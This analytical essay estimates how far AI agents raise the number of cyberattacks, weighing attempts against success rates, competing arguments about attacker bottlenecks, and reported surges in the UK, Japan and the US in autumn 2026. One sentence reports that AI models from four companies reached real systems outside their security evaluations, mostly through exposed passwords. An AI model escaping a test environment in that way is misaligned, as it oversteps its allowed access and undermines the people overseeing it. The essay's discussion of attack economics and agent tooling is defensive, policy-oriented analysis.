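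The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The language model supplied the estimates for eight of them, and its output gave two reasons, that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure. Free frameworks such as ARTEX may since have weakened the second reason. The models also leave out defenders' responses, which could bring the damage back down.

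### How attempts can outweigh success

The number of attempts can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, which gives 400 successful attacks. AI could increase that total by raising the success rate, the number of attempts or both.

| | Attempts per attacker | Success rate | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
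| Without AI | 20 | 2% | 400 |
| AI raises success only | 20 | 3% | 600 |
| AI raises attempts only | 100 | 2% | 2,000 |
| AI raises both | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |

The higher success rate multiplies compromises by 1.5, and the extra attempts multiply them by 5. SaferAI's method divides the increase in proportion to the logarithms of these factors, which assigns 80% to the extra attempts and 20% to the higher success rate. Without the extra attempts, attackers would need a success rate of 15% to reach 3,000 compromises.

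A trial that gives everyone the same challenges, as RAND's did, measures only the change in the success rate. In this example, it would show a gain of one percentage point but would not test the assumption that the result mostly depends on.

That assumption is also the easiest to exaggerate. The total of 3,000 requires the hundredth attempt to be as likely to succeed as the first, but attackers presumably try the easiest targets first. If the 80 extra attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the total is:

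1,000 × (20 × 3% + 80 × 1%) = 1,400

Attackers also need time to profit from each victim. If 1,000 attackers carry out 3,000 compromises but each has time to negotiate only two ransoms, they earn nothing from at least 1,000 of the compromises.

Damage can grow much more slowly than the number of victims. If the original 400 victims lose $100,000 each and the other 2,600 are smaller organisations that lose $10,000 each, the number of victims rises by a factor of 7.5 while total damage rises by a factor of only 1.65, from $40 million to $66 million.

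### The case that exploits are not the limit

Whether attackers would make 100 attempts instead of 20 depends on what was holding them back. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe responds to predictions that Claude Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities would cause an explosion of attacks. Saxe argues that most attackers were not held back by a shortage of exploits. They use the easiest method that gets them money, secrets or disruption, and most can already succeed with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities.

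Saxe points out that similar predictions about earlier technologies did not come true. Convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes are now cheap and easy to use. If capability alone caused attacks, these tools should have produced a flood of fraud and misinformation, but Saxe sees only gradual adoption. Using a new exploit against real targets takes more skill than writing phishing messages with AI, so he expects adoption there to be even slower.

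A reader replied that reported losses to Internet crime in the United States rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average increase of 38% a year. But by the reader's own account, losses were already rising in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Losses can also rise without more attacks if each victim loses more.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked at counts of phishing attacks. The FBI recorded no notable increase between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. If that closure reduced phishing more than ChatGPT's writing help increased it, writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers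 may have been slow to adopt AI.

They list four things that make attackers more likely to adopt an AI tool: lower costs, larger scale, ease of use for beginners, and help in evading defences. An agent that finds and runs public exploits does well on the first three but badly on the fourth, because it generates a lot of detectable activity. The case for adopting it is therefore stronger than for the chatbots in their case study, which they judged only a moderate risk.

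A third version of the argument is that attackers avoid the work of changing methods. In the work-averse attacker model of Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams, preparing a new exploit takes a lot of one-off work, so attackers put it off while the old one still makes money. This would explain why attackers took about 600 days to replace an exploit at scale in the research described earlier. Suppose a newer exploit would earn an attacker an extra $200 a week but costs $20,000 to adapt and test. The new exploit would take 100 weeks to pay for itself, so the attacker may well keep the old one.

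But the same model implies that attackers will switch sooner if the work becomes cheap. If an agent can adapt public code for $1,000, the attacker recovers the cost of switching to the newer exploit in five weeks. Attackers' aversion to work is therefore a reason to expect little change only if AI systems leave most of the work to them.

Saxe's argument has a similar limit, because it is strongest against the claim that attackers need new vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities are already on his list of easy methods, and an agent that makes them even easier to exploit could increase their use without changing what attackers want. Attackers' models may also tend to use easy methods. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests,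 mostly through basic means such as exposed passwords.

### Organisations once not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, agree that attackers have more vulnerable targets than they can handle, but draw the opposite conclusion. They think attackers are limited by skilled human labour, so if AI replaces it, they can reach the organisations they used to ignore.

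Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to patch. According to British government figures they cite, only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Some companies may have neglected security because they correctly judged that nobody would bother to attack them, but whether that remains true depends on how much effort an attack takes.

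Suppose an attacker expects to make $10,000 from a successful attack on a small company. If each attempt takes $500 worth of labour, the attacker needs a success rate of more than 5% to make a profit. If an agent can make the attempt for $20, the rate only needs to be above 0.2%. A company that the attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into therefore becomes profitable to attack when the cost of an attempt falls from $500 to $20, even though neither its software nor the exploit has changed.

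Making attacks easier to attempt could lower the average success rate while increasing the number of victims, because attackers would start trying targets where attacks usually fail. Researchers who tracked only the success rate might mistake its decline for an improvement in security.

Attackers face deterrents besides expense. Murphy and Stone note that the threat of arrest deters some attackers, and an agent that makes a hundred times as many attempts may leave more evidence. Attackers must also still do the work that follows a break-in, unless AI does that too. This work is a weaker deterrent, because they do it only for victims already compromised, but it limits how many of those victims one person can exploit.

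The main disagreement with Saxe is about whether attackers would carry out more attacks if they could. A criminal who makes money from every victim would, at least until negotiating ransoms or selling data becomes the new bottleneck, but a spy who wants one company's designs may have no use for a thousand other victims. Saxe's claim that exploits are plentiful is compatible with Murphy and Stone's claim that labour is scarce. If both are true, an agent that runs old exploits would cause more additional attacks than one that discovers new ones.

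### The rise in autumn 2026

Reports from late 2026 fit that combination fairly well. In September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies were already warning about AI, but attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that AI was helping to uncover far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

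Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The change of message may partly reflect how long it takes to investigate incidents. The statements also differ in subject, since the earlier ones compared attacks with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities and the later one described attackers using agents on already familiar weaknesses.

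The NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that the AI tools gave typical attackers "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Agents instead worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This supports Saxe's view that most attackers don't need new exploits, and Murphy and Stone's view that cheaper labour leads to more attacks. The evidence suggests that a tool can increase the number of attacks without offering new techniques. It also casts some doubt on SaferAI's finding about attempts per attacker, since the NCSC describes greater scale. But the agency gave no count, so the rise could come from existing attackers doing more, from newcomers or from both.

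Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com. It had received fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily rate therefore rose fivefold, from about 10 in September to 52 in those 16 days of October.

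These figures count reports of breaches rather than attacks, and one attack can produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on Plaid's KARTE service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October.

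The KARTE attack came too late to affect October's figure, but similar attacks on service providers may have inflated it. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 162 reports in 16 days, so it received 668 more than expected. For duplicates to explain the whole rise, these 668 reports, or 80% of the total, would have to come from a few shared service providers. That is possible, since breaches at such providers surged in October, but in November they made up only 52 of the 237 cases in a private survey that counted breaches differently.

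Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the date of a report is weak evidence of when the attack happened. Some of October's reports could concern older intrusions that companies found only when news of other breaches made them look. But the figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

The figures also can't show whether attackers started attacking organisations they used to ignore. Of the 830 reports, 588 concerned breaches that affected fewer than 100,000 people, but without the same breakdown for earlier months, we can't tell whether small breaches became more common. The companies named in the news included Sony Life, Bandai Namco and All Nippon Airways. Large companies can have poor security too, but these were already well known enough to be targets before AI.

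On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. It did not say how many incidents there had been. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI also did not name the agencies attacked or say who was responsible, and that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

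### How much of the rise is due to AI

The FBI's warning has the most direct evidence that attackers used AI. It describes traces that the ARTEX framework can leave in network traffic and behaviour typical of agents, such as quickly changing a request after it fails. Investigators can use these signs to link an intrusion to an agent, although attackers can disguise some of them.

The evidence for Japan is weaker. *Double Trouble* says only that people think many of the breaches involved AI. That is plausible, given that CyberStrikeAI was used in the campaign against Japanese targets, but the commission's totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

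AI could also have contributed in ways unrelated to exploits. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise to better translation, which makes Japanese companies easier targets for foreign hackers. Attackers can use AI to write convincing emails in Japanese without using public exploit code.

AI's share of detected attacks may be higher than its share of all attacks. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so investigators probably notice a larger share of attacks by agents than of quiet intrusions by skilled people. Agencies that have just learned to recognise ARTEX will also find more of it.

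Even a perfect count of attacks that involved AI would not measure counterfactual uplift, because some of those attackers would have succeeded with older tools. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX greatly reduces the time needed to combine attack techniques. Faster work leads to more victims only if attackers use the time saved to attack more targets.

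The role of public exploit code is even harder to determine. "Familiar weaknesses" can mean old vulnerabilities with public exploits, but also stolen passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC's examples, a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, require no exploit code. The FBI mentions AI agents using newly discovered passwords. In the FortiGate campaign, passwords worked far better than known exploits, many of which failed because the targets were patched or unreachable.

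Each of these unknowns makes a large difference. The table starts with Japan's 668 additional reports and applies two sets of invented shares.

| | Low shares | High shares |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intrusions, not duplicate reports | 50% | 90% |
| Of those, carried out with an agent | 60% | 90% |
| Of those, would not have happened without it | 50% | 80% |
| Of those, relied on public exploit code | 25% | 60% |
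| Additional intrusions using public exploit code | 25 | About 260 |

Either result is consistent with the published figures. The last row also wouldn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because some agents would not have needed to fetch the code.

Better records could narrow the range. If retrieval of public exploits is driving the rise, attacks on vulnerabilities with public code should have grown faster since September than attacks on similar vulnerabilities without it. If agents mainly save labour, break-ins through stolen passwords should have grown about as fast as attacks using public code. Incident investigators often learn how an attacker got in, so agencies could publish a breakdown of attacks by entry method without waiting for a controlled trial.
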